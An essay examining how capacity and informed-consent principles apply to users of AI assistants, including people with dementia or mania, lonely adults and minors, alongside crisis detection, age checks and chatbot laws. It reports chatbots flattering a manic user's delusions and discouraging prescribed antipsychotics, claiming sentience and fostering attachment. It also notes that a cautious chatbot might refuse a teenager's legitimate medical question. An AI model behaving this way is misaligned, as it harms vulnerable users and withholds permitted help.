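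The patient must be able to express a choice and keep to it long enough for others to act on it. She must understand the relevant information and remember it while she decides. She must also appreciate that it applies to her. A woman who can explain what gangrene is but insists that her own black toes are only dirty does not meet this requirement. She must also be able to reason by comparing the options in light of what she cares about, though she doesn't have to reach the conclusion her doctor prefers.

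The law generally presumes that adults have capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone lacks capacity. Capacity depends on the decision and on when it is made. A man too delirious from an infection to decide about surgery may be able to decide two days later, and a woman with dementia may be able to manage her shopping but not the sale of her house.

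AI providers also treat adult users as capable, but they have no clinician who might notice a reason to doubt it.

### Three users

Suppose a woman with early Alzheimer's disease takes a tablet for high blood pressure every morning. At eleven she types, "I forgot my tablet. Should I take it now?" The assistant says yes, which is common advice for a missed dose. But she had already taken it at eight, and a second tablet could make her faint.

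She can express a choice, though she may ask again in twenty minutes and make a different one. She can probably understand a short answer. Appreciation is harder, because people with dementia often don't realise how poor their memory has become. If the assistant adds "unless you may have taken it already", she may be certain that this doesn't apply to her. Once she accepts that she might have forgotten, she may be quite able to reason that missing one tablet usually matters less than fainting on the stairs. A pill box with a compartment for each day would help her more than any explanation.

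A person in mania can have plenty of information and no doubt about himself. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, slept about five hours in six nights, and talked at length to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o. He believed that his brain had become perfect and that scientists should study it. ChatGPT told him he had "a billion-pound brain" when he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire.

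This man could express choices and could probably understand a definition of mania, but he couldn't appreciate that it described him. ChatGPT made this harder. When he asked what mania was, it explained that people with mania usually lose insight, but treated his question as a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. Because his reasoning began from a false belief about his brain, even sensible steps could lead him to dangerous conclusions. ChatGPT did give him some sound advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan.

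His doctors found that he lacked capacity to consent to admission and detained him under mental health law. Some weeks later, in another hospital, he again declined olanzapine. This time his doctors judged that he had capacity to refuse it and stopped the drug, although they thought he should take it. He had used AI at home and at work for several years before he fell ill, so any consent he gave then could have been valid. That consent formally remained in effect when he could no longer judge what the assistant told him.

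A widower who talks to an assistant for two hours every evening may worry his daughter. He knows it is software, he knows the provider could change or withdraw it, and he prefers it to a silent house. He has all four abilities required for capacity. Loneliness gives him a strong reason to want the conversations, but it doesn't stop him from understanding them. His daughter's view that he should join a club instead isn't evidence that he lacks capacity.

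### Whether risk raises the bar

Many ethicists think that the more a choice could harm the person making it, the more capacity it requires. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend this view in *Deciding for Others* (1989), arguing that a standard of capacity has to balance respect for people's choices against protection from harm. On this view, a patient might have enough capacity to accept a life-saving injection but not enough to refuse it.

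Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair find this asymmetry hard to accept. Both choices are about the same injection, so someone who understands it well enough to consent to it seems to understand it well enough to refuse it. The rule could also let doctors call patients incapable simply for disagreeing with them.

The risk of a decision might affect how sure others should be that someone has capacity, without changing how much capacity she needs. This would keep much of what is attractive in the view. Walking a tightrope takes the same skill with or without a net, but a circus manager would reasonably want more proof of the skill if there were no net. This version of the view suits AI assistants fairly well. An assistant can answer a question about buttermilk immediately, but it should ask the woman with the tablet whether she could have taken it already. It would have more reason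 to question a man who wanted to stop his antipsychotic than one who wanted directions to the hospital.

### Vulnerability that develops during use

Research ethics rules often protect people by category, such as prisoners or patients with dementia. In the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, Julian De Freitas and Glenn Cohen describe "contextual vulnerability", a temporary susceptibility that interacting with an AI itself produces and that doesn't depend on belonging to a group.

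A widower signs up for an AI assistant in January because he wants help with crosswords. By June he is telling it about his wife every night, and at one in the morning on the anniversary of her death, he asks whether he should sell the house. He would have passed any test of capacity when he consented in January, and would probably pass one later that morning. But after months of confiding in the assistant, he may give its opinion more weight than he would ever have agreed to at the start.

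The man in mania is a less clear-cut example, because drugs probably explain most of his condition. But his attachment to ChatGPT grew out of the conversation. After recovering, he wrote, "It's scary to think how vulnerable and dependent on the feedback I became." *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. A capacity check at sign-up would therefore miss them.

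Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model classified the 391,562 messages, and the researchers checked samples of its classifications. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is consistent with the interaction creating attachment, but people who are already attached may both express romantic interest and keep chatting.

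Contextual vulnerability is better understood as a reason to ask for the widower's consent again before the assistant advises him about his house, while assuming that he can decide. If the concept implied incapacity, it would be too broad to be useful, because people who are grieving or falling in love are also susceptible, and nobody thinks they should lose the right to make decisions.

### How many users are in crisis

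The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted its percentages into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
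| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures greatly. Software that wrongly flagged one user in 1,400 would produce a rate of about 0.07 percent even if nobody were psychotic or manic, unless the company corrected for the errors. The software could also miss people who hide their symptoms or express them indirectly.

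These figures don't show how many users lack capacity. Someone who is thinking about suicide may still be able to decide about her job or her medicine, and the woman with dementia wouldn't appear in any of the three rows. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis, since any service with 800 million users will have many who are ill.

OpenAI's later publications cover how its models respond more than how many users are in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that the company developed with more than 80 mental health specialists. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test has 1,215 artificial conversations, and their mix of topics doesn't reflect how often those topics come up in ChatGPT. The test's share of emergencies, 28.3 percent, is therefore not a new estimate of how many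 users need urgent help.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

Shah and Morrin's case shows that a chatbot can praise a delusion at length, but it can't establish that the praise made the patient worse. Shah and Morrin call any contribution speculative because the drugs are the more likely cause. He might have been just as ill without a chatbot, or found the same encouragement in a book about spiritual awakening.

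In Aarhus University's *New research*, Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. They also found 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Doctors hadn't asked every patient about chatbots, so neither number shows how common these effects are. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg". He considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, but agrees that the study doesn't prove a causal link.

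Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found 28 patients at an American medical centre whose clinicians had recorded that chatbot use worsened their psychosis. That was 0.013 percent of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.07 percent, although the researchers say the two converge. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed. The hospital figure covers more than three years and includes only cases where clinicians recorded the chatbot's effect.

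Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI for ordinary purposes. If this difference is real, it is a problem for disclosure, because a warning addressed to people with psychosis would miss those who don't yet know they have it. But the numbers are small, and clinicians may ask more questions when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. Most of the 28 had also received psychiatric treatment before. The researchers judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

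Twenty-four of the cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which flattered users unusually often. The timing suggests that flattery may have played a part, but by then many more people were using chatbots and clinicians had started hearing about "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) notes that the term is not an established diagnosis and concludes that the evidence can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, six conceptual and one a test with simulated users.

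Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a plausible mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerabilities and heavy use interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. To test this, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without the chatbot, or with one that disagreed more. They could not ethically assign people with psychosis to a flattering chatbot, but they could follow patients closely as AI providers replace one model with another.

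A risk can be material before anyone has proved it. In Futurism's *OpenAI Says It Will Let Users Add Trusted Contacts*, John Jacquez, who has schizoaffective disorder and is suing OpenAI, says he "never would've touched" ChatGPT had he known it could reinforce delusions. That is easier to say in hindsight, but a reasonable person with his diagnosis would surely want to know about reports of this risk. Futurism noted in March 2026 that OpenAI gave new users no warning that extensive use could affect their mental health. Moon and colleagues propose a facts label with a field for whether a tool suits people with serious mental illness, but they designed it for mental health products, and Jacquez was using a general assistant.

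### Detecting distress

A provider can use software to look for signs of a crisis, since it can't have a psychiatrist assess every user. Even good software will raise many false alarms, because most users are not in crisis.

Suppose 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, and software detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, the software would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 who show these signs and miss 150. It would also flag about 9,985 others, so only about 12 percent of its alarms would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of users showing these signs, *s* the share of them the software detects and *f* its false-alarm rate among everyone else, the share of correct alarms is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For half of the alarms to be correct here, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about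 0.135 percent.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the assistant shows a helpline number to ten thousand people who don't need it, most will lose a few seconds, but calling the police about them could do terrible harm. OpenAI uses some milder responses, such as moving sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions.

Even safety messages can do harm. Kahlon and colleagues describe interviews in which users felt rejected by these messages at their lowest point, and one began to self-censor. A person who has learned to avoid the words that bring up the helpline is harder to help the next time.

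Language models often recognise explicit statements about self-harm but miss subtler ones, according to Wrigley and Hanson of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation. They add that some American states require "evidence-based methods" of detection, although no widely accepted method works reliably outside a clinic. Even clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable.

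The loss of privacy is substantial because the software may have to infer a user's mental health from what he writes. A company could end up with a record that a widower is probably depressed, even though he never told his doctor he was. These inferences also don't measure capacity. The software might flag the widower for crying about his wife but miss the woman about to take a second tablet, because she would look like any other customer with a question about medicine.

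### Safer defaults for everyone

A provider could avoid much of this guesswork by making the assistant's ordinary answers safe for people it can't identify. For example, the assistant could tell everyone who asks about a forgotten tablet not to take another if they might already have taken one. Users with good memories would need only a second to read this warning, and it may prevent the woman with dementia from falling.

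*The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) explains that an answer that is harmless to most people can mean something different to someone with a psychiatric illness, so average users are a poor guide here. Most people would laugh if an assistant called them a prophet, but someone in a manic episode might resign from their job. Training assistants not to say such things takes very little away from other users.

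There is some evidence that providers can improve how their models respond to people in crisis. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* gives OpenAI's own figures for long simulated conversations about self-harm. Newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in roughly 99 percent of responses, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. These tests measure what the models write, so they don't show how much better real users fared.

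Safer defaults become paternalistic when they take away something that competent people value. A novelist may need to write a suicide scene, and the widower may want a warm voice at night. If a provider made its assistant cold towards everyone because warmth harms a few, the widower would lose company he had good reasons to choose. The case for a universal rule is strongest when the rule protects people a lot and takes very little from them, as with the tablet.

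### A trusted contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults nominate someone it may alert (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). IT Brief New Zealand reports that the nominated person must accept within a week. If software detects what may be a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may contact this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained reviewers assess the case before any message goes out, ideally within an hour. The contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't receive the conversation. According to HT World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature*, OpenAI accepts that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is going through.

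This respects capacity better than alerting relatives without permission, because the user chooses the contact in advance and can remove them. Human review should also prevent some false alarms. But the people at greatest risk may not want such alerts. Sophie Rottenberg, whose death is the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), had told a chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her case doesn't show how common such secrecy is, but Futurism says some people confide in a chatbot precisely to avoid telling anyone else. The alerts also concern self-harm, so they might not have reached the manic man's partner.

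### Helping people decide for themselves

Supported decision-making assumes that someone who struggles with a decision may be able to make it with help. The person chooses a supporter, such as a sister or a friend, who explains the options and helps her express her choice, but she makes the decision. The Mental Capacity Act similarly requires others to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before they treat her as unable to.

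An assistant could provide some of this help itself. It could give the woman with dementia one short step at a time, ask her to look at her pill box, and repeat the answer as often as she liked. With her permission, it could also send her questions about medicines to her sister. But a supporter can start to control the person she is helping. A sister who reads every question may learn about a new boyfriend or a visit to a lawyer, so the woman should be able to share one subject and keep the rest private. She may also need help with those settings, and might forget that she agreed to them.

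A user whose illness comes and goes could set rules for the assistant while well. Shah and Morrin's patient had restrictions on his chatbot use imposed in hospital, and agreed to keep them after his insight had improved. A person with bipolar disorder might similarly tell an assistant to stop discussing business plans with him after midnight, or to suggest calling his brother if he says he no longer needs sleep. It is harder to decide what the assistant should do when he tries to cancel a rule. If he can cancel it instantly, it won't protect him in mania, and if he can't cancel it at all, a company is overruling an adult who may be well. A two-day delay that he had chosen himself would be a reasonable compromise for a rule about business plans, but a bad one for a rule that kept him from getting help.

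## Capacity of minors

Traditionally, the law presumes that children, unlike adults, can't decide for themselves, so doctors ask their parents.

A parent's agreement isn't quite informed consent, because it authorises something that will happen to someone else. In 1995 the American Academy of Pediatrics proposed calling it parental permission, and asked doctors to seek the child's assent as well. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, describe assent as a child's uncoerced agreement after an explanation that suits her development. A six-year-old can't weigh the risks of an anaesthetic, but a nurse can explain that the mask will make her sleepy and ask if she is ready. Parents must also decide in the child's interests, and a court can overrule them if they refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life.

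### Gillick competence

In 1980 the British health department advised doctors that, in unusual cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, went to court to stop this. She lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985).

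Lord Scarman held that parents' right to decide about treatment ends once the child is mature enough to understand fully what the doctor proposes. His test for contraception was demanding. The girl had to understand the medical advice, the moral and family questions it raised, and the emotional effects of a pregnancy. Lord Fraser gave doctors more practical guidance. They should try to persuade the girl to tell her parents. If she refused, they could still treat her, provided that she understood the advice, she would probably have sex anyway, her health might suffer without treatment, and treatment was in her best interests.

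Doctors now call a child who passes Scarman's test for a particular decision "Gillick competent", and some American states have similar rules for "mature minors". In England and Wales, the law presumes that 16- and 17-year-olds can consent to treatment. But Allen and colleagues point out that *Gillick* mainly gives young people a right to say yes. Parents or courts may still override a competent child's refusal if the treatment is in her best interests. Wicclair's objection to treating adults' consent and refusal differently seems just as strong for minors.

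A doctor judges Gillick competence by talking to the child. Allen and colleagues leave this judgement to clinicians even when a chatbot explains the operation to a young patient. AI providers have nobody to make the judgement, so they mostly go by age.

### How adolescents make decisions

In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982), Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell asked 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 what they would do about imaginary cases of diabetes, epilepsy, depression and bed-wetting. The 14-year-olds generally understood the options and reasoned about them as well as the adults did. The nine-year-olds did worse at both, though they often made sensible choices. The participants were mostly healthy, bright and middle-class, and their choices had no consequences for them.

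Later research suggests that the calm setting helped. Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg (2005) had people play a driving game that rewarded risk, alone or with friends present. Players aged 13 to 16 took more risks with friends, while those over 24 hardly changed. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Skills such as memory and planning reached adult levels at about 16, but self-restraint kept developing after 18.

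These results suggest that a 15-year-old decides best when she has time, isn't upset and isn't trying to impress anyone, not that teenagers are incapable of deciding. Those conditions are usually met when she asks about homework, but often aren't when she writes to a chatbot boyfriend at midnight. The friends in the driving game were human, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can have the same effect.

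### How many young people use assistants

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of the nine-year-olds. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13.

The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed about 5,500 young people of the same ages in schools. According to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), 90 percent had used a chatbot. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that 58 percent use one for schoolwork and that a similar number turn to one when they are sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

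In the survey, young people who used AI when distressed had worse mental health and were more likely to have thought about or attempted suicide. The foundation's Kayla Anderson cautions that distress may lead young people to chatbots, rather than chatbots causing the distress. Anne Maheux, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the survey, suspects that both happen. In her group's preliminary research, middle schoolers who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time. This is better evidence than a single survey, but something else, such as losing a close friend, could make a child both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot for companionship.

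Estimates of how many teenagers use companion chatbots depend on what counts as one. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a report in which roughly half of teenagers said they used them, 24 percent at least weekly and 11 percent daily. The committee notes that general assistants such as ChatGPT can also serve as companions.

### Three uses at fifteen

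Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses an assistant to check her chemistry homework. She needs to understand that its answers may be wrong, that her school may call it cheating, and that she won't learn much if it does the work for her. Most 15-year-olds can understand this, and so can many 12-year-olds. Teenagers already seem aware of the cheating risk. In Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026), a survey of 1,003 users aged 13 to 17, the drawback they chose most often was being accused of cheating. If the girl relies on the assistant too much, she may fail a test, but she can then change how she studies.

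The girl then asks whether a morning-after pill would still work three days after sex. She needs to understand that the answer depends on which pill she takes, that a pharmacist could check it, and that a wrong answer could leave her pregnant. She should also know who might read her question. Her decision is close to the one in *Gillick*, and a girl competent to take the pill is presumably competent to ask about it. But if she had anorexia, she might not be competent to rely on an assistant's advice about dieting, because the illness could stop her from appreciating that the dangers applied to her.

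A 15-year-old girl talks at night to a companion chatbot that plays her boyfriend. She may know that it is software, though 46 percent of the teenagers in one survey said that using a chatbot felt like talking to a human. To give informed consent, she would also need to understand that the company gains when she keeps talking, that she could become more attached than she intends, and that the company could change or remove the character. It is much harder to tell her how a year with a boyfriend who never needs anything might affect her later relationships. Adults can accept unknown risks, as volunteers in drug trials do. But she has little experience to compare this relationship with, and the restraint she would need to stop when infatuated or upset is still developing at her age.

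A minimum age of 13 excludes younger children who can consent to using an AI assistant for help with chemistry, but it admits some teenagers who can't yet consent to having an AI boyfriend. Raising the minimum to 18 would prevent a teenage girl from having an AI boyfriend, but it would also stop her from asking the assistant about the contraceptive pill in private. The age of 13 wasn't based on research into capacity. It comes from a 1998 US federal privacy law that requires online services to get a parent's permission before they collect personal data from children under 13. Many companies find it easier to exclude those children.

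### What providers do about age

Children can get past a request for their date of birth by lying. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to predict whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, based on signals such as the times of day they are active and the age of their account. If the software predicts that a user is a minor, or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers. An adult can undo this by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

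Age-prediction software misses some minors and mistakes some adults for minors. Suppose a tenth of users are minors, and the software identifies 90 percent of them but misclassifies 5 percent of adults. Among a million users, it would flag 90,000 minors and miss 10,000. It would also restrict 45,000 adults, a third of everyone it flagged. The company could miss fewer minors by flagging more doubtful cases, but then more adults would have to show their faces to have the restrictions lifted.

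Several companies also offer parental controls. According to the Assembly committee, OpenAI's let a parent link their account to a teenager's, turn off memory and get an alert if the system detects acute distress. Meta gives parents summaries of chats and lets them set daily time limits, and xAI protects the settings of a children's mode with a PIN. These controls help only if a parent sets them up and the child keeps using that account instead of opening another.

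Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters, went further after families sued it over harm to their children. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use the service to make videos and stories. Removing only the riskiest use fits the differences between the three uses better than a single minimum age does. But it also took away characters that some teenagers had grown attached to, with only a few weeks to adjust.

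### What American states require

By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and nine of those laws take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports special protections for minors in all but New York's and Rhode Island's laws. Most require reasonable measures to block sexual content, prevent emotional manipulation and give parents some control. Connecticut's law is stricter and forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

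Most of these duties apply only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that what a provider "knows" may depend on what information it collects. Such a rule can reward a company for not asking users their age. Colorado and Georgia try to prevent this by requiring commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia requires only efforts proportionate to the risk that a minor could reach sexual content.

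In 2025 California's legislature passed *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors' use. On September 10, 2026, he signed *SB 1119* (2026), or Adam's Law, which instead sets conditions for offering chatbots to children. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, the bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

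Under the new law, an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. In the main method, described in The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*, a parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone or computer, and the device passes an age bracket to apps without anyone showing photo ID. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026) gives the brackets as under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. An age bracket reveals much less than a selfie or a passport, but the method fails if a teenager sets up her own phone and lies about her age, or borrows an adult's phone.

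Operators that admit children must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They may not sell children's personal information from chats or use it to target advertisements, although they may show a child an ad related to an interest she expresses in the current session. They may use the information only for limited purposes, such as providing the service she asked for and keeping her safe. Operators therefore probably can't train future models on it, unless they can persuade a court that training is necessary to maintain the service.

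Only a parent with a linked account can change certain default settings. These defaults turn off notifications and memory of earlier conversations (with looser memory rules from age 16), and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The law doesn't count the parents of an emancipated 17-year-old as parents for this purpose, so it seems nobody could change that teenager's defaults.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent chatbot behaviour such as expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, or discouraging her from taking a health worry to a suitable adult. Parents can't turn these protections off. These rules make sense if a 15-year-old usually lacks the capacity to consent to a romantic companion. A parent can't consent to one for her, just as a parent's permission doesn't entitle a surgeon to perform an operation that would harm her.

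By January 2028, operators must test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. This resembles Willis's proposal to test whether customers understand a product, but the law sets no pass mark and doesn't require operators to test whether children and parents understand the risks. Independent audits start in 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companies that make only companion chatbots.

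The timing of SB 1119 also looks like a mistake. An earlier California law requires companion chatbots to remind known minors at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. SB 1119 removes this rule without setting a later date for the removal. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) says that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties begin on July 1. For six months, California's children may have neither the old reminders nor most of the new protections.

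### Federal proposals and other countries

In October 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. When California passed its own bill ten months later, Senator Padilla said the state was filling a "regulatory void" left by the federal government.

Italy uses something closer to the medical model. Since October 2025, children under 14 have needed a parent's consent to use AI. From 14, they can consent to the related data use themselves if the company's information is easy to find and understand. This gives some weight to a teenager's own understanding, but it applies the same rule to using AI for help with chemistry and using it as a boyfriend. Australia regulates by content instead. Industry codes in force since March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep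 minors away from sexual material and material that encourages self-harm, and to check ages where that risk exists.

### Whether parents can consent instead

Parents who give permission need to understand the product, but many don't. Maria Raine, whose son Adam the California law is named after, said at the signing that "so many of us parents did not understand the dangers back then" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026).

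Parents may have caught up somewhat. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 90 percent of parents of teenage users had talked to their child about chatbot safety in the past year. Parents and teenagers also reported the same rate of daily use by teenagers, 51 percent. But matching totals don't show that each parent is right about their own child, and a parent who knows that their child uses an assistant every day may still not know that the child asks it about dying.

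A parent who links their account to a child's agrees to months of conversations on subjects nobody can predict. Few parents have time to read them all, and a child who knows that a parent reads everything may stop writing about anything important, which may make the child look safer without reducing the risk.

Sometimes a child needs help with a problem that a parent is causing. A boy may want to know whether what his father does to him counts as abuse, or how to tell his parents that he is gay when they have said they would throw him out. If the assistant needed his parents' permission to discuss this, or sent them the conversation, he would lose a source of help and might be in more danger. The California law takes some account of such cases by letting chatbots give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and by not requiring a parent's permission before a child can use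 one.

Its rule on suicide is a compromise. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will harm herself, it must notify a parent with a linked account, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both. The operator may not choose to notify a parent if this would risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child when it does notify a parent. An earlier draft, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required operators to notify parents within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of harm, including harm unrelated to suicide.

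The final version is better for the boy with the violent father, but only if the company knows about the violence. If he has never mentioned it, the software may detect only that he is suicidal and has a linked parent. For most suicidal children, though, a parent who knows can stay with them and remove whatever they planned to use, which a crisis line can't do. A company that always chose the crisis line would comply with this part of the law, but many parents willing to help wouldn't know their child was suicidal.

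Most teenagers seem to accept some supervision. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 84 percent said they would be okay with a parent checking their chat history, and 81 percent thought warning parents about concerning questions would help. These results support offering such tools but don't justify imposing them on everyone, because the 16 percent who didn't agree to chat history checks may include many of the teenagers with the best reasons to refuse.

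Restrictions on what an assistant may discuss also have drawbacks. SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child, or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support. A cautious company might have its chatbot refuse her question about the morning-after pill, or end the conversation when she says she is lonely. An evening of chemistry revision would also count toward the two-hour limit if the assistant qualifies as a companion chatbot.

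Medicine gives older teenagers more privacy than California's defaults, under which a 17-year-old needs a parent to switch on notifications. In England, a 17-year-old can consent to surgery. For chatbots that explain treatment, Allen and colleagues recommend parental consent for under-16s, with more independence for those who are Gillick competent. They would let 16- and 17-year-olds decide for themselves and would require their consent before a parent could interact with the system.

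Lord Fraser's advice to doctors suggests how an assistant could respond to the girl's question about the pill. It could encourage her to tell her mother or another adult she trusts, answer the question even if she won't tell them, and suggest she see a pharmacist. It could do this without deciding whether she is Gillick competent, because she is safer with an accurate answer either way.

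## Whether reliance is voluntary

An adult user may understand an assistant well and still rely on it because somebody left her little choice. The teacher signed because her brother threatened to throw her out of his house, so her consent was invalid. Few users of AI assistants face threats like that, so the harder problem is deciding which milder pressures also invalidate consent.

### Threats, offers and other influences

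In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish coercion, manipulation and persuasion. Bloche (1996) explains in *Beyond Autonomy* that, in their view, one person coerces another by intentionally presenting a severe and credible threat that the other can't resist. Persuasion leaves a person's choice free because it offers reasons she can judge for herself. Manipulation lies between the two. A manipulator may change a person's options, information or emotional state. Some manipulation is mild enough that her choice remains substantially her own.

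Bloche describes a case in which persuasion and coercion were hard to separate. In 1988 a nurse at a New York hospital told Carol Doe, who was five months pregnant, that she had HIV. By Doe's account, the head of obstetrics said it would be wrong not to have an abortion and that the hospital's high-risk clinic would no longer treat her. He remembered being much less directive. If he only gave his opinion, and gave it accurately, most bioethicists would say that Doe could still decide freely. But if he threatened to cut off her prenatal care, her agreement to an abortion could hardly count as informed consent.

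To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off if they refuse, and to make them an offer is to propose making them better off if they accept. Telling the two apart requires a baseline for comparison. In *Coercion*, Kiener recounts Robert Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to behave.

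The philosopher Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline, arguing that someone is coerced only if another person proposes to make her worse off than she has a right to be and she is morally entitled to give in. Having no good alternative isn't enough. A patient who will die unless surgeons amputate her leg has only one acceptable option, but her consent is valid because the surgeons' offer doesn't make her worse off than she has a right to be.

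Joel Feinberg thought that some offers are coercive. He imagined a millionaire who will pay for a poor woman's child's life-saving treatment only if she sleeps with him. Wertheimer's test makes it hard to call this coercion if the millionaire owes her nothing, though one can still condemn him for exploiting her. The disagreement matters for AI assistants because many users have bad alternatives that the provider did nothing to cause.

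### An employer that requires an assistant

In mid-2025 a Microsoft executive told staff that "using AI is no longer optional" and urged managers to consider AI use when judging performance, according to ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad*. In a survey cited in Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren't just encouraging workers to use AI. They're enforcing It*, 42 percent of technology workers said in October 2025 that their manager expected them to use AI in their daily work, up from 32 percent eight months earlier.

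Kiener notes that on views like Wertheimer's, "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not coercive, because an employer may legitimately say it. A programmer who uses an assistant because her job requires it has therefore validly agreed to use it. Her consent would be invalid if her employer made a demand it had no right to make, such as telling her to discuss her depression with the assistant.

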